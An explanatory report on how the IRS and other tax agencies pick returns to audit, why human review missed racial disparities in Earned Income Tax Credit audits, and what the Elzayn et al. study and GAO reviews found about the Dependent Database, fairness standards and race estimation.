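# Why human review failed to catch bias in how tax agencies choose whom to audit

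## How tax agencies choose whom to check, and who reviews the choice

Audit selection is how a tax or benefit agency decides whose returns and claims to check. In an audit, the agency asks a taxpayer for documents or an explanation, then accepts the return or changes it. Many agencies first use computers to rank returns by how likely they are to contain an error, and these agencies have long assured the public that people review the results. In the United States, the Netherlands and elsewhere, those reviewers worked for years without noticing that members of some groups were audited far more often than members of others. The selection process determined what information the reviewers saw, which explains much of why they missed the disparity.

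### From millions of returns to a short list

Tax agencies can't check everyone, mainly because staff time is limited. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, received about 161 million individual returns for tax year 2023. By the end of its 2025 fiscal year, it had audited 0.36% of individual returns for tax years 2015 to 2023, according to the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. Even an audit done entirely by letter, as 81% of those the IRS closed in fiscal 2025 were, takes up an examiner's time. The number of examiners is also falling. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the IRS began 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than a year earlier, partly because of staff cuts, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*.

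Tax agencies choose which returns to audit in stages. They first check returns against rules, which are simple conditions, such as two taxpayers claiming the same child or a claim conflicting with a custody record. Returns that meet one of these conditions get a risk score, which ranks them by how likely they are to contain an error. Managers set the workload, the number of audits the staff can handle, in advance. A computer sorts the flagged returns by score, and the agency audits from the highest score down until it has filled the workload. The IRS follows roughly this sequence for tax credits that it can pay out as refunds, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

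No fixed score makes a return worth auditing. An agency may audit a return in a year when it has many examiners but not audit the same return in a year when it has few. Because the workload in a given year is fixed, auditing one person means not auditing someone else.

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, treat choosing whom to audit as an optimisation problem. There are N taxpayers, and taxpayer i's return understates the tax due by δᵢ. The variable aᵢ is 1 if the agency audits taxpayer i and 0 if it does not. The agency chooses the aᵢ to make the sum of δᵢ × aᵢ as large as possible while keeping the audited share, the sum of the aᵢ divided by N, within a budget K. The paper sets K at 0.644%, the average share of returns the IRS audited from 2010 to 2014. The agency doesn't know δᵢ before the audit, so it has to use a model's prediction instead.

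The data behind the prediction are often proxies too, meaning data that stand in for other data. An agency cannot see which home a child sleeps in, so it consults birth and custody records, which can carry information that nobody intended. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, but it does use birth records that link children to their parents. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that the father's details were missing substantially more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns. A father whose details are missing loses the match that would have made his return look safer, and the blank entry partly stands in for his race.

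### Four points at which people can review

People can intervene when they write the rules and set the aim, when they look at a flagged case, when they periodically review the whole system, and when a taxpayer complains or appeals.

The people who write the audit rules and set their aim decide what kind of error is worth finding, which records to consult and how many audits of each type to do. These choices affect who gets audited, even though they can look technical. Black and colleagues tested two possible aims on nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, using the same kind of model each time (a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees). When they trained it to predict whether a return was wrong by more than $200, only 3.5% of the audits it selected ended without a change, and it selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes. When they trained it to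 predict how many dollars a return was short, 23.3% of audits ended without a change, but it raised about $10.2 billion a year instead of about $3 billion and moved many of the audits to high earners. People setting the aim can see that they are choosing between counting errors and counting dollars, but to find out who will be selected, they have to run the rules on real returns.

Case review means that a person examines one selected return. In some agencies the reviewer can drop the return before any letter goes out, while in others the reviewer sees it only after the audit has begun. This is probably what most people picture when an agency promises human review. A reviewer can spot a typing mistake or an out-of-date custody record, but doesn't see the returns that weren't selected and can't work out audit rates from a single file. Sometimes nobody does this review. According to Elzayn and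 colleagues, the IRS's main program for auditing claims of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for low- and moderate-income workers, selects returns without anyone reading them first.

In a model review, staff examine the selection system itself, including its rules, data and overall results. This is the natural place to compare results across groups, but whether reviewers do so depends on the figures they request. A common one is the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without altering the return. The IRS treats a low rate as success, but the rate covers only audited returns, and unanswered letters help lower it. GAO pointed out that the IRS counts default audits as changes. These are audits the agency closes against the taxpayer because the reply was missing, insufficient or unsigned.

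Complaints and appeals are the last stage of review. The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal 2025 and reports that taxpayers disagreed with the result in 2.5% of them. This low rate is weak evidence that the agency picked the right people, because an appeal settles only whether the return was correct. Taxpayers who made a real error have no case, even if the selection was lopsided, and those who never answer the letter are unlikely to get as far as an appeal. People who weren't audited don't complain, so complaints and appeals don't show whom the system favours.

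### Disparity, bias and three standards of fairness

A disparity is a difference between groups in how often their members are selected, whatever the cause. Elzayn and colleagues measure it as the difference between two groups' audit rates, and they estimate that Black taxpayers in the US are audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. A disparity alone does not prove that the selection is flawed, since one group might simply make more errors. Bias here means a disparity that comes from the selection rule, its data or its aim, and that differences in misreporting do not explain. Deciding whether a disparity is bias therefore requires a standard for fair selection.

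Under equal selection rates, the agency audits the same share of each group. This is easy to check, and there is a good argument for it, because an audit burdens even people who have done nothing wrong, and a low-income family may have to wait for a frozen refund during the audit. But Black and colleagues point out that even a perfect selector would fail this standard unless the groups misreport at exactly the same rate. If 40% of one group and 20% of another have errors, an agency that audits only people with errors will usually audit the groups unequally.

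A different standard is equal hit rates across groups. The hit rate is the share of selected cases with a real error, which is 100% minus the no-change rate. The standard is appealing because an agency that selected one group on weaker evidence would tend to have a lower hit rate for that group. The agency can also calculate the rate from its own closed cases, but this leaves out everyone it did not audit.

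Equal treatment of equal misreporting means that two people with the same error face the same chance of an audit, whichever group they belong to. Black and colleagues distinguish a weaker version (equal true positive rates), which covers only people with errors, from a stronger one (equalized odds), which also requires equal chances for people without errors. Elzayn and colleagues go further by sorting EITC claimants into bands by how many dollars they underreported and comparing audit rates within each band. Equal treatment of equal misreporting comes closest to what most people mean by unbiased selection, but it is the hardest standard to check.

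A piece of arithmetic ties the three together. For any group, let s be the share the agency audits, h the hit rate, e the share with an error, and t the share of those with an error whom the agency audits. Then

s × h = e × t

because both sides count the same people, the members of the group who have an error and get an audit. Now take two groups with equal s and equal h. Their e × t must be equal too, so t can be equal only if the groups have the same error rate. Where error rates differ, an agency that finds any errors at all cannot meet all three standards, and somebody has to decide which one gives way.

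Whichever fairness standard is chosen, the final audit list has to meet it, not just the model. Black and colleagues trained a model under a constraint that should have equalised audit rates across income groups, then kept only the top 0.644% of its ranking. Audit rates on that short list were still unequal.

### What an agency never learns from flagged cases

An agency can calculate the audited share and the hit rate directly from its files, but not the error rate, because it learns whether a return is wrong only by auditing it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are recorded only for cases that someone chose to examine. Medical researchers face a similar problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces back to 1983. If doctors order the definitive test only for patients they already suspect have a disease,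 their records give a distorted picture of how accurate those suspicions are.

Audit selection can reinforce its own bias. Suppose the rules flag claims about children and ignore income. The audits then find errors in child claims. If staff train the next model on those audits, its data contain many child-claim errors and few income errors, so it ranks child claims high again. The hit rate looks good throughout, and the files show no sign of missed errors because those errors are on returns that nobody audited.

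Random audits fix this. The agency picks some taxpayers at random and checks their returns regardless of their scores, so the results show errors across the whole population, including those that no rule would flag. The IRS's National Research Program audits about 15,000 returns a year this way, almost line by line. It samples some kinds of taxpayer more heavily than others, then weights the results to match the population. With these results, the equation above gives the missing quantity, t = s × h ÷ e. Elzayn and colleagues did essentially this for each band of underreporting, taking the audit rates and detected errors from ordinary audits and the true distribution of errors from 71,878 random ones.

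People disagree about how many random audits an agency needs. These audits take examiners' time and fall on many people whose returns are correct, and the IRS has been under pressure to do fewer. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), some of whom work at the IRS, tested alternatives using data from random audits from 2006 to 2014. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted errors did well on revenue but gave badly skewed estimates of misreporting in the population. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced the skew but was not guaranteed to remove it. They proposed choosing returns by lottery, with a higher chance for riskier returns, and dividing each result by the return's chance of selection, so that a return with a 1-in-100 chance counts as 100 returns. This removes the skew and raised about as much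 money as the other methods, but the estimates were noisier. It works only if every return has some chance of selection, because the calculation can't account for returns that could never be chosen.

Random audits can also miss well-hidden income, even when auditors check a return line by line. This weakness matters most for people with the highest incomes.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an agency pays a credit to 10,000 claimants, 2,000 in group A and 8,000 in group B. In each group 30% of claimants have an error, which makes 600 people in A and 2,400 in B. In A, 400 of the errors concern children (such as claiming a child who lived mostly with someone else) and 200 concern income. In B, 400 concern children and 2,000 concern income.

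The agency built its system to find only child errors, and the system has no field for group. The agency audits the 400 people with the highest scores, 200 in group A and 200 in group B. In each group, 90% of the audits find a child error and the rest find nothing wrong. The hit rate is therefore the same in both groups, even though the agency audits 10% of A and 2.5% of B.

If a careful reviewer reads all 400 files, finds real, well-documented errors in 360 and drops the 40 mistaken selections, 180 audits remain in each group. That is 9% of A and 2.25% of B, so the gap is still fourfold. Appeals don't close it either, because at most 20 people in each group have grounds to win. A manager who asks for the number of audits by group sees 200 for each, which looks perfectly balanced.

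The gap shows up in a table that splits the figures by group and counts everyone whom the agency could have audited:

| | Group A | Group B | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 200 | 200 | Case files |
| Audits that find an error | 180 | 180 | Case files |
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% | Case files |
| All claimants | 2,000 | 8,000 | Claims register |
| Share of claimants audited | 10% | 2.5% | Case files and register |
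| Claimants with an error | 600 | 2,400 | Random audits |
| Share of those with an error who are audited | 30% | 7.5% | All three |
| Share of those without an error who are audited | 1.4% | 0.4% | All three |

Counting claimants by group is enough to reveal the disparity. An agency that does not record group membership has to estimate it; the IRS, for example, does not record race. To learn whether the disparity is bias, the agency also needs random audits. If it audited 500 randomly chosen claimants from each group, it could expect to find about 150 people with errors in each. About 100 of the 150 in A would have errors concerning children, compared with about 25 in B. The groups misreport equally often, and the whole gap in audit rates comes from the kind of error the system targets. If the agency had pursued both kinds of error with the same accuracy and picked evenly among the people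 who had them, its 400 audits would have gone to about 80 people in A and 320 in B, or 4% of each group.

The system catches child errors at the same rate in both groups, 180 of 400 (45%) in A and in B. Someone who thinks child errors are the ones that matter, or that income errors cost too much to check, could defend the system on that ground. That may be a good reason to accept the disparity, but the disparity still does not result from how much the groups misreport, so it is bias by the definition above.

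Real groups may also differ in how often they make errors, and that can change whether the same audits appear biased. Suppose the 400 audits stay the same, but 60% of A and 15% of B have errors. Each group then contains 1,200 people with errors, and the agency audits 15% of them in both. The fourfold disparity in audit rates and the hit rates are unchanged, but people with errors now have the same chance of being audited in either group. People without errors are still more likely to be audited in A, where the agency audits 2.5% of them, than in B, where it audits 0.3%.

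## The racial gap in IRS audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claims

The claims register in that example listed everyone's group. The IRS has no such list for race, so nobody could directly calculate audit rates by race. There were hints of a disparity, such as K. M. Bloomquist's 2019 observation that the ten most heavily audited US counties were mostly Black and the ten least audited were mostly not. But a county average reveals little about individual taxpayers, and tax returns are private.

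On his first day in office, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programs affect racial equity. This led Treasury economists to let a Stanford team work with anonymised tax returns, according to Stanford HAI (2023), the university's institute for human-centred AI. The resulting study, by Elzayn and colleagues, including economists at the IRS and the Treasury, came out as a working paper in January 2023 and in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in February 2025. It covers about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, the latest year for which the IRS had finished nearly all its audits, and about 780,000 non-random audits of those returns.

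Most of the study concerns the EITC. In 2014 the credit paid up to $496 to a taxpayer without children and up to $6,143 to one with three or more, and about 28 million returns claimed it. Many of the problems with claims come from the rules on children. A claimant must be the child's parent, grandparent, aunt or another listed relative, and must have lived with the child for more than half the year. The IRS did 94% of its audits of 2014 claimants by letter, and in about two-thirds of cases it held back the refund until the audit ended. By one IRS estimate, a taxpayer spends about 30 hours on an audit by letter.

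### Estimating race from a name and an address

The authors used a method called Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). It starts with the share of Americans who are Black and adjusts it three times:

odds that a taxpayer is Black = (Black share ÷ non-Black share) × f × s × g

Here f is how many times more common the taxpayer's first name is among Black people than among everyone else, and s is the same ratio for the surname. The ratio g is how many times more likely a Black person is than anyone else to live in the taxpayer's census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people.

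If 12% of the population is Black, the starting odds that a hypothetical taxpayer is Black are 12 to 88. If f is 3, s is 2 and g is 4, the odds rise 24-fold, to about 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 77%.

The first-name figures came from mortgage applications, the surname figures from the 2010 census and the neighbourhood figures from a census survey. The researchers had all three for 73% of returns and used what they had for the rest. Multiplying the ratios assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, but relatives share surnames and often live near each other, so the surname and the address partly give the same information.

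The output is the probability that the taxpayer on each return is Black, and the analysis used these probabilities directly instead of assigning each taxpayer a race. The probability was below 10% for 77% of returns and above 90% for only 4.4%. Labelling only the taxpayers above 90% as Black would have identified just 29% of the Black taxpayers in a sample where race could be checked.

### Putting bounds on the true gap

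Probabilities make it harder to count audits by group, and the authors did it in two ways.

The first is a weighted count. A return with a 77% probability of belonging to a Black taxpayer counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one, and so does any audit of it. For example, 100 returns might each have a probability of 50%, and 50 of them might in fact belong to Black taxpayers. If the IRS audits three of the Black taxpayers and one of the others, the weighted count still assigns two audits to each group, so it misses the gap among people whose names and addresses give the same probability.

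The second is a regression, which fits a straight line relating audit rates to the probability that a taxpayer is Black and takes the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%. It can err the other way. Some distinctively Black names are more common among people with lower incomes, and the IRS audits some low-income groups more, so the regression attributes to race an effect that comes from income.

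Let Y be 1 if the IRS audits a return and 0 otherwise, B be 1 if the taxpayer is Black and 0 otherwise, b be the estimated probability and D be the true gap in audit rates. If the probabilities are accurate on average, then in a large sample

weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] ÷ Var(B)

regression estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] ÷ Var(b)

Var is the variance, E is an average, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two things tend to rise together. The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black people more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with a higher estimated probability. When both are positive, the true gap must lie between the two estimates.

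The weighted estimate always equals the regression estimate multiplied by Var(b) ÷ (b̄ × (1 − b̄)), where b̄ is the average probability. That factor would be 1 if names and addresses identified everyone's race with certainty. Here it is about 0.6, so the width of the range reflects how uncertain people's race remains given their names and addresses.

Checking whether both covariances are positive requires taxpayers whose race is on record. North Carolina required voters to state their race until 1993 and has asked them to since. Researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers, 47% of those in the state, to voter records by name and address. Both covariances were positive in the matched records, which also let the researchers measure the gap directly. After they weighted the sample to resemble the whole country, the gap was 1.28 percentage points, within the national range of 0.81 to 1.34.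 For EITC claimants it was 2.39 points, within a range of 1.95 to 2.89. Among people who didn't claim the EITC, the measured gap was 0.27 points, above the supposed ceiling of 0.18, so the ceiling for that group is unreliable.

Registered voters in one state do not perfectly represent all taxpayers. However, voter records from six other states gave similar covariances, and the gaps were similar for tax years 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018. Estimating race from neighbourhood alone widened the range of the estimated gap to between 0.70 and 1.74 points but did not change the gap's direction.

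Outside work also suggests that the gap is not an artifact of the method. Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2025), in *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation*, compared BIFSG with tax data that included people's race. BIFSG overstated the chance that non-White people are White, so it understated the differences in EITC between White and other taxpayers. This result may not carry over to audits, which they did not study. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates* (2024), by the same researchers, warned that ordinary standard errors give false precision because they ignore the noise in estimating race. When Elzayn and colleagues allowed for that noise, the confidence interval was 0.73 to 0.91 percentage points for their lower estimate of the audit gap and 1.17 to 1.46 for their upper one, both well above zero.

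### How large the gap is and where it lies

By the weighted count, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of everyone else, a gap of 0.81 points and a ratio of 2.9. By the regression, it audited 1.71% and 0.36%, a gap of 1.34 points and a ratio of 4.7. The IRS audited 0.54% of all returns that year. Nearly the whole gap is in audits by letter. Examiners audited both groups in person at almost the same rate, about 0.1%.

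The IRS audited between 3.0% and 3.7% of Black EITC claimants, 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate for non-Black claimants, which was between 0.8% and 1.0%. Among people who didn't claim the credit, the racial gap was only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points. Before the study, one explanation for the overall gap was that Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other people. Black taxpayers would therefore face more audits even if the IRS treated all claimants alike, but this doesn't explain the gap among claimants.

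Among EITC claimants, the racial gap in audit rates was widest for single men with children. Among these men, the IRS audited 7.73% of Black claimants and 3.46% of non-Black claimants, according to Stanford HAI's report on the working paper. Black taxpayers made 21% of all EITC claims and received 43% of EITC audits.

The published study attributes 70% to 73% of the overall gap to this unequal treatment of claimants, 20% to 21% to Black taxpayers claiming the credit more often, and the rest to the gap among people who didn't claim it. Early accounts and NYU Law's *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection Calls for Immediate Action* put the share from unequal treatment at nearly 80%.

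The share of the overall racial audit gap that comes from different audit rates among claimants depends on which group's claim rate is used, a choice that can't be made by calculation alone. By the weighted count, the audit rates of Black and other claimants differ by 1.95 points. At the Black claim rate of 32.4%, this difference adds 0.63 points to the overall gap, or 78% of its 0.81 points. At the non-Black claim rate of 17.3%, it adds 0.34 points, or 41%. The researchers prefer the version that uses each group's own claim rate. Across all their versions the share runs from 32% to 83%, so "about 70%" is a fair summary only if the choice of claim rate is stated. With the non-Black claim rate, the difference in how often people claim the credit accounted for about half of the overall gap, much more than early accounts of the study suggested.

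In the study, audits selected through the Dependent Database (DDB), the automated system that ranks credit claims, account for 78.5% of the racial audit gap among EITC claimants. The DDB produced 74% of the audits of claimants.

When the study compared claimants with similar incomes and families who filed the same way (alone or with a paid preparer), the gap fell from between 1.96 and 2.90 percentage points to between 1.42 and 2.09. Excluding audits triggered by two people claiming the same child barely changed the gap. Deliberate discrimination against these claimants is unlikely, because the system has no field for race and runs mostly without human involvement. The study couldn't rule it out for higher-income taxpayers, where staff may have more say in who is audited.

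### What happens when the IRS looks for something else

Researchers compared four rules for choosing whom to audit. They treated the random audits of EITC claimants from 2010 to 2014 as the whole population of claimants and used each rule to select 1.45% of it, the actual EITC audit rate.

Two of the rules count all underreported tax, and the other two count only overclaims of three refundable credits: the EITC, the Additional Child Tax Credit and the American Opportunity Tax Credit, which is for education. For each aim, the authors ranked returns once by the errors examiners found and once by the errors a random forest predicted. The first ranking, which the authors call an oracle, is impossible in practice, but it shows which returns would be selected under each aim if prediction were perfect.

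| Rule for choosing 1.45% of EITC returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Errors found per year | Audit cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $3.98 billion | $23 million |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $2.30 billion | $13 million |
| Known total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $8.86 billion | $99 million |
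| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $4.11 billion | $134 million |
| The IRS's actual choice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – |

A system designed to find credit overclaims selects Black claimants for audit more often than others, while one designed to find all underreported tax selects them less often. The dollar figures are the changes examiners proposed before any appeals, and the IRS doesn't collect all of that money.

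The explanation lies in the kinds of mistakes people make. Among returns selected with perfect knowledge of credit overclaims, 80% wrongly claimed a dependant and 27% underreported business income. Among those selected with perfect knowledge of all underreporting, the shares are 27% and 86%. Credits have a maximum, which limits the Treasury's loss from a wrongly claimed child, but the loss from hidden income has no such limit. Suppose an electrician earns $90,000, much of it in cash, and reports $18,000, which is low enough to qualify for the EITC. An audit would take away the credit, but most of the bill would be tax on the missing $72,000. A rule that counts only credits gives that return a middling score.

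The errors also differ by race. The researchers estimate that 27% to 31% of Black claimants wrongly claimed a dependant, compared with 15% to 16% of other claimants. They didn't study why, but they suggest that lower marriage rates among Black Americans are a likely contributor, because an unmarried person who lives with a partner generally can't claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child. Non-Black claimants were more likely to underreport very large amounts of business income. By the weighted count, 1.97% of them were among the top tenth of people who underreported business income, compared with 1.03% of Black claimants.

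These findings rest on simulated rules because the IRS keeps its real ones secret. It shared details with members of the research team but let them publish little. The simulation seems close to the real system. Selecting audits by predicted credit overclaims produces a gap of 1.75 percentage points, compared with an actual gap of 1.96 in the same weighted count. Real EITC audits also follow the team's predictions of credit overclaims closely but its predictions of total underreporting only weakly. According to public documents, the DDB is meant to find people who aren't eligible for refundable credits.

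### How much comes from the prediction model

The choice of aim explains which group is audited more, but not the full size of the gap. If the IRS knew every credit overclaim in advance and pursued only those, Black claimants' audit rate would be 1.08 percentage points higher than that of non-Black claimants. With predictions instead, the gap is 1.75 points. The actual gap is 0.21 points larger, presumably because the study's model differs from the real one. Under the other aim, non-Black claimants would be audited more, and prediction widens that gap from 0.89 to 1.26 points.

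The simulated model made more mistakes at Black claimants' expense. Among claimants the perfect credit ranking would not audit, it selected 2.24% of Black claimants and 0.89% of others. Among those the perfect ranking would audit, it missed 72% of Black claimants and 82% of others. The paper breaks the extra 0.67 points into three parts. Unequal false alarms add 1.33 points, unequal misses add 0.13, and 0.80 is subtracted because a model that gets so many cases wrong also reproduces less of the real difference in overclaiming.

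The DDB, the IRS's own measure of how likely a return is to include an ineligible child, shows a similar pattern. Random audits found that, among claimants whose children were eligible, it wrongly rated 5% of Black claimants and 3% of others as high risk. Among claimants with an ineligible child, it missed 76% of Black claimants and 84% of others.

Birth records may explain part of the gap. The father's Social Security number was missing for children on 53.6% of Black claimants' returns and 36.9% of other claimants' returns, while the mother's was missing on around 15% for both groups. Fathers are more likely to appear on a birth certificate when the parents are married. A missing father's number makes his return look riskier, which is also consistent with the wide racial gap among single men.

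A better model could probably narrow the gap without changing the aim. The authors took the 20 inputs that mattered most to their credit model, dropped the six that varied most by race and retrained it. The new model found about as many errors at the actual audit rate, with a substantially smaller gap. The IRS uses a different model, so dropping the same inputs might not work there, and the authors present the exercise only as a sign that improvement is possible.

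The published study also revises an earlier explanation. In January 2023, Elzayn and colleagues named three policies that raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers, the first of which was designing the system to keep the no-change rate (the share of audits that lead to no adjustment) low. Shaw's *How the Tax World Has Responded to Stanford's Study on Black Audit Rates*, an analysis for a tax news service, gives the same explanation. For the final version, the researchers trained models to predict whether a return had an error above $100 instead of how large the error was. This widened the gap when the models targeted all underreported tax but narrowed it when they targeted credit overclaims. Since the IRS pursues credit overclaims, a preference for likely errors over large ones doesn't explain the gap among EITC claimants.

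### Cost, and whether the alternative would work

Looking for all underreported tax would be expensive because the IRS would audit many more EITC returns with substantial business income, which here means more than $25,000 in gross receipts. Their share of EITC audits would rise from 3% to 93%. Each costs about $370 to audit, compared with about $23 for other EITC returns. As the table shows, the yearly cost would rise by $121 million, from $13 million to $134 million, and the errors found would rise by about $1.8 billion, from $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion.

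Tom Hertz, an IRS economist and one of the study's authors, doubts that the agency could get that result. Shaw reports that Hertz said in June 2023 that he and three colleagues had largely replicated the headline gap and found it fairly stable over time. But he called the revenue estimates unrealistic for everyday audits. They hold only if every audit is as thorough as a random one, which takes about 18 hours. An ordinary EITC audit by letter takes about an hour and a half, so the IRS could do only one full audit in the staff time it now spends on twelve audits by letter.

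The published version answers part of Hertz's objection by recalculating the costs from the hours that examiners spend on random audits. The yearly cost came to $408 million for the broader aim and $113 million for credits, and the extra $295 million is still far below the extra $1.8 billion. The paper accepts that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns in the short term, and suggests that it could check more business income by letter. Recalculating the costs doesn't answer the harder part of the objection, which concerns the errors found. The simulation can't show how much of the electrician's cash income an examiner would find by sending a letter asking for receipts, because its errors all come from close to line-by-line audits. The direction of the racial gap under the broader aim is therefore better established than the extra revenue.

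The study also keeps the number of EITC audits fixed, although the IRS could shift audits from the credit to other returns. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the lower half. EITC audits are cheap, but these estimates suggest that an extra dollar would bring in more if spent auditing people with high incomes.

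### Whether the gap is bias

Black claimants overclaim refundable credits more often, but this explains only part of the gap in audit rates. If the IRS knew about every credit overclaim and chose audits on that basis, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points, compared with the actual 1.96. The study also found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had overclaimed credits by similar amounts.

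That last comparison could overstate the gap among large overclaims because it takes audited people's errors from ordinary audits, including the default audits of people who never replied. Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, and silence doesn't prove that a claim was wrong, as the authors note elsewhere. Some Black claimants who appear to have overclaimed a lot may therefore have been entitled to the money. The simulated rules use only random audits, so this problem should affect them less.

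Most of the disagreement is about which errors count. If every dollar of underreported tax counts equally, a perfectly informed IRS would audit Black claimants less than others, so misreporting explains none of the gap. If only credit overclaims count, misreporting explains about 1.08 percentage points of the gap, leaving 0.88 points, or 45%, unexplained. By this report's definition of bias, which includes disparities that come from a system's aim, the whole gap is bias. Someone who thinks the IRS has good reason to care more about credits can reject that definition but would still have to explain the 0.88 points.

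The IRS has reasons to care more about credits. The government estimates that around a quarter of EITC money goes to people who aren't entitled to it or who receive too much. The rate rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*. Federal law requires agencies to measure such improper payments. The IRS also faces political pressure, which goes back at least to 1997, when House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to keep funding the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement.

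The authors reply that the law requires less than people tend to assume, and they seem to be right. It effectively sets a minimum number of random audits of EITC returns, which the government needs to estimate the improper payment rate. It doesn't stop the IRS from changing how many ordinary audits it does, and Congress hasn't told the agency to prioritize credit overclaims over other errors.

The practical case for the IRS's priorities is stronger. An audit before the refund goes out stops a wrong payment from leaving the Treasury, whereas tax on hidden income has to be collected from someone who may no longer have the money. A dollar of detected credit overclaim may therefore be worth more to the government than a dollar of detected unpaid tax. The study lists this among the factors its simulations leave out, and it could shrink the advantage of the broader aim by an amount the study did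 not measure.

In *Do Black Taxpayers Matter?*, a legal analysis of IRS audit practices, Kemker (2024) questions officials' use of high error rates to justify auditing the credit's claimants heavily. The credit's complicated rules cause many of those errors. Congress wrote the rules on who may claim a child, and the IRS can't change them, but it can decide how many of its audits to devote to enforcing them.

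## What IRS reviewers checked and what they left out

The IRS chooses whom to audit mostly in one division, which until recently was called Wage and Investment. It audits claims for refundable credits, all by mail. In fiscal 2022 it did 326,850 audits, and GAO counted how many it had selected by each method.

| How the division selected the return | Audits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The DDB | 264,577 | 80.9% |
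| Referral from the IRS program that screens refunds for false income and withholding | 46,190 | 14.1% |
| Items the law does not allow | 6,995 | 2.1% |
| Referral from another part of the IRS | 4,828 | 1.5% |
| Manual classification | 4,260 | 1.3% |

In manual classification, a staff member decides whether to audit a return and on which issues. About one audit in 77 began that way. Staff may also have used their judgement in referrals from other IRS offices, but even counting all of those, people chose fewer than 3% of the audited returns. Staff reviewed almost no cases before selection, so any human check on the DDB had to come from the people who planned the audits, maintained the rules or handled the replies.

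### A return's path through the DDB

Suppose a single father claims the EITC for his nine-year-old daughter, who lives with him. The IRS uses the DDB to run his return through a set of rules. Some rules use only tax records to check whether anyone else has claimed the girl, how the father files, what kinds of income he reports and how large his credits are. Others compare the return with two outside databases. The Federal Case Registry, from the Department of Health and Human Services, contains child-support orders and custody records. Kidlink, from the Social Security Administration, contains birth records that link children to their parents.

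The DDB automatically flags a return that these databases contradict and is less likely to flag one they seem to confirm. Suppose a court gave custody of a girl to her mother, and the girl later moved in with her father without anyone updating the registry. The father's claim is correct, but the DDB flags it.

A second model then gives the flagged return a risk score. The IRS used this model, called Systems Research and Application (SRA), from 2009 until replacing it in 2024. The model came from a search of past audit results for patterns that predicted how an audit would end. It had 44 rules of its own that predicted a change to the return, each with a confidence value for the strength of the prediction. A return's score depended on how many rules it triggered and the total of their confidence values.

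GAO noticed that under this method, a return could trigger every rule that another triggered, plus others, yet get a lower score, as can happen with an average. If the father triggers one rule with a value of 90, his average is 90. If a neighbour triggers the same rule and another with a value of 60, the neighbour's average is 75, so the father ranks higher even though there is more evidence against the neighbour.

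The computer then removes returns that the IRS has already picked for other reasons and fills the workload with the highest-ranked of the rest. If the father's score is high enough, the IRS holds back his credit and the system sends him a letter asking for proof. Nobody at the IRS has looked at his return up to this point. If he sends documents, an examiner evaluates them.

### The work that people did

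Before this, staff decide how many audits of each type to do each month. They use a planning tool that predicts the results of future audits from those of past ones. Staff can set it to optimise for money protected or collected, the no-change rate, audit time or the share of taxpayers who reply, within the limits of staff hours and the supply of flagged returns. In recent years they have chosen money protected or collected. Managers settle the final plan.

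Officials told GAO that different aims tend to produce similar plans. A plan built only to protect revenue looks much like one built only to shorten audits. GAO concluded that the IRS might be able to add fairness between groups as a goal without much harm to the others. But the similarity could also mean that the flagged returns give planners few options. In that case a new goal would change little, and the IRS would have to change the rules that flag the returns.

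In 2021, officials said the IRS also had no overall plan that weighed credit claims against other kinds of noncompliance, according to *The Earned Income Tax Credit Examination Compliance Strategy Can Be Improved* (2021), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Each division planned its own audits, and this one gave 75% to 78% of them to the EITC. Over ten years, EITC audits averaged almost 31% of all IRS audits, while the credit accounted for about 11% of the tax that individuals failed to report. The planners therefore never considered whether to pursue credit overclaims or all underreported tax, the choice that determines which racial group is audited more under the simulated rules.

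The main model review was a yearly meeting on the DDB. In 2015 it lasted three days and brought together more than two dozen officials, including two executives, according to GAO's *IRS Return Selection* (2015). They went over new laws and past audit results. To change the criteria, they sent a formal request, which several offices had to approve before programmers could act on it. The staff who revised the criteria had no formal training in doing so, but officials said most were executives or senior managers with at least 20 years' experience.

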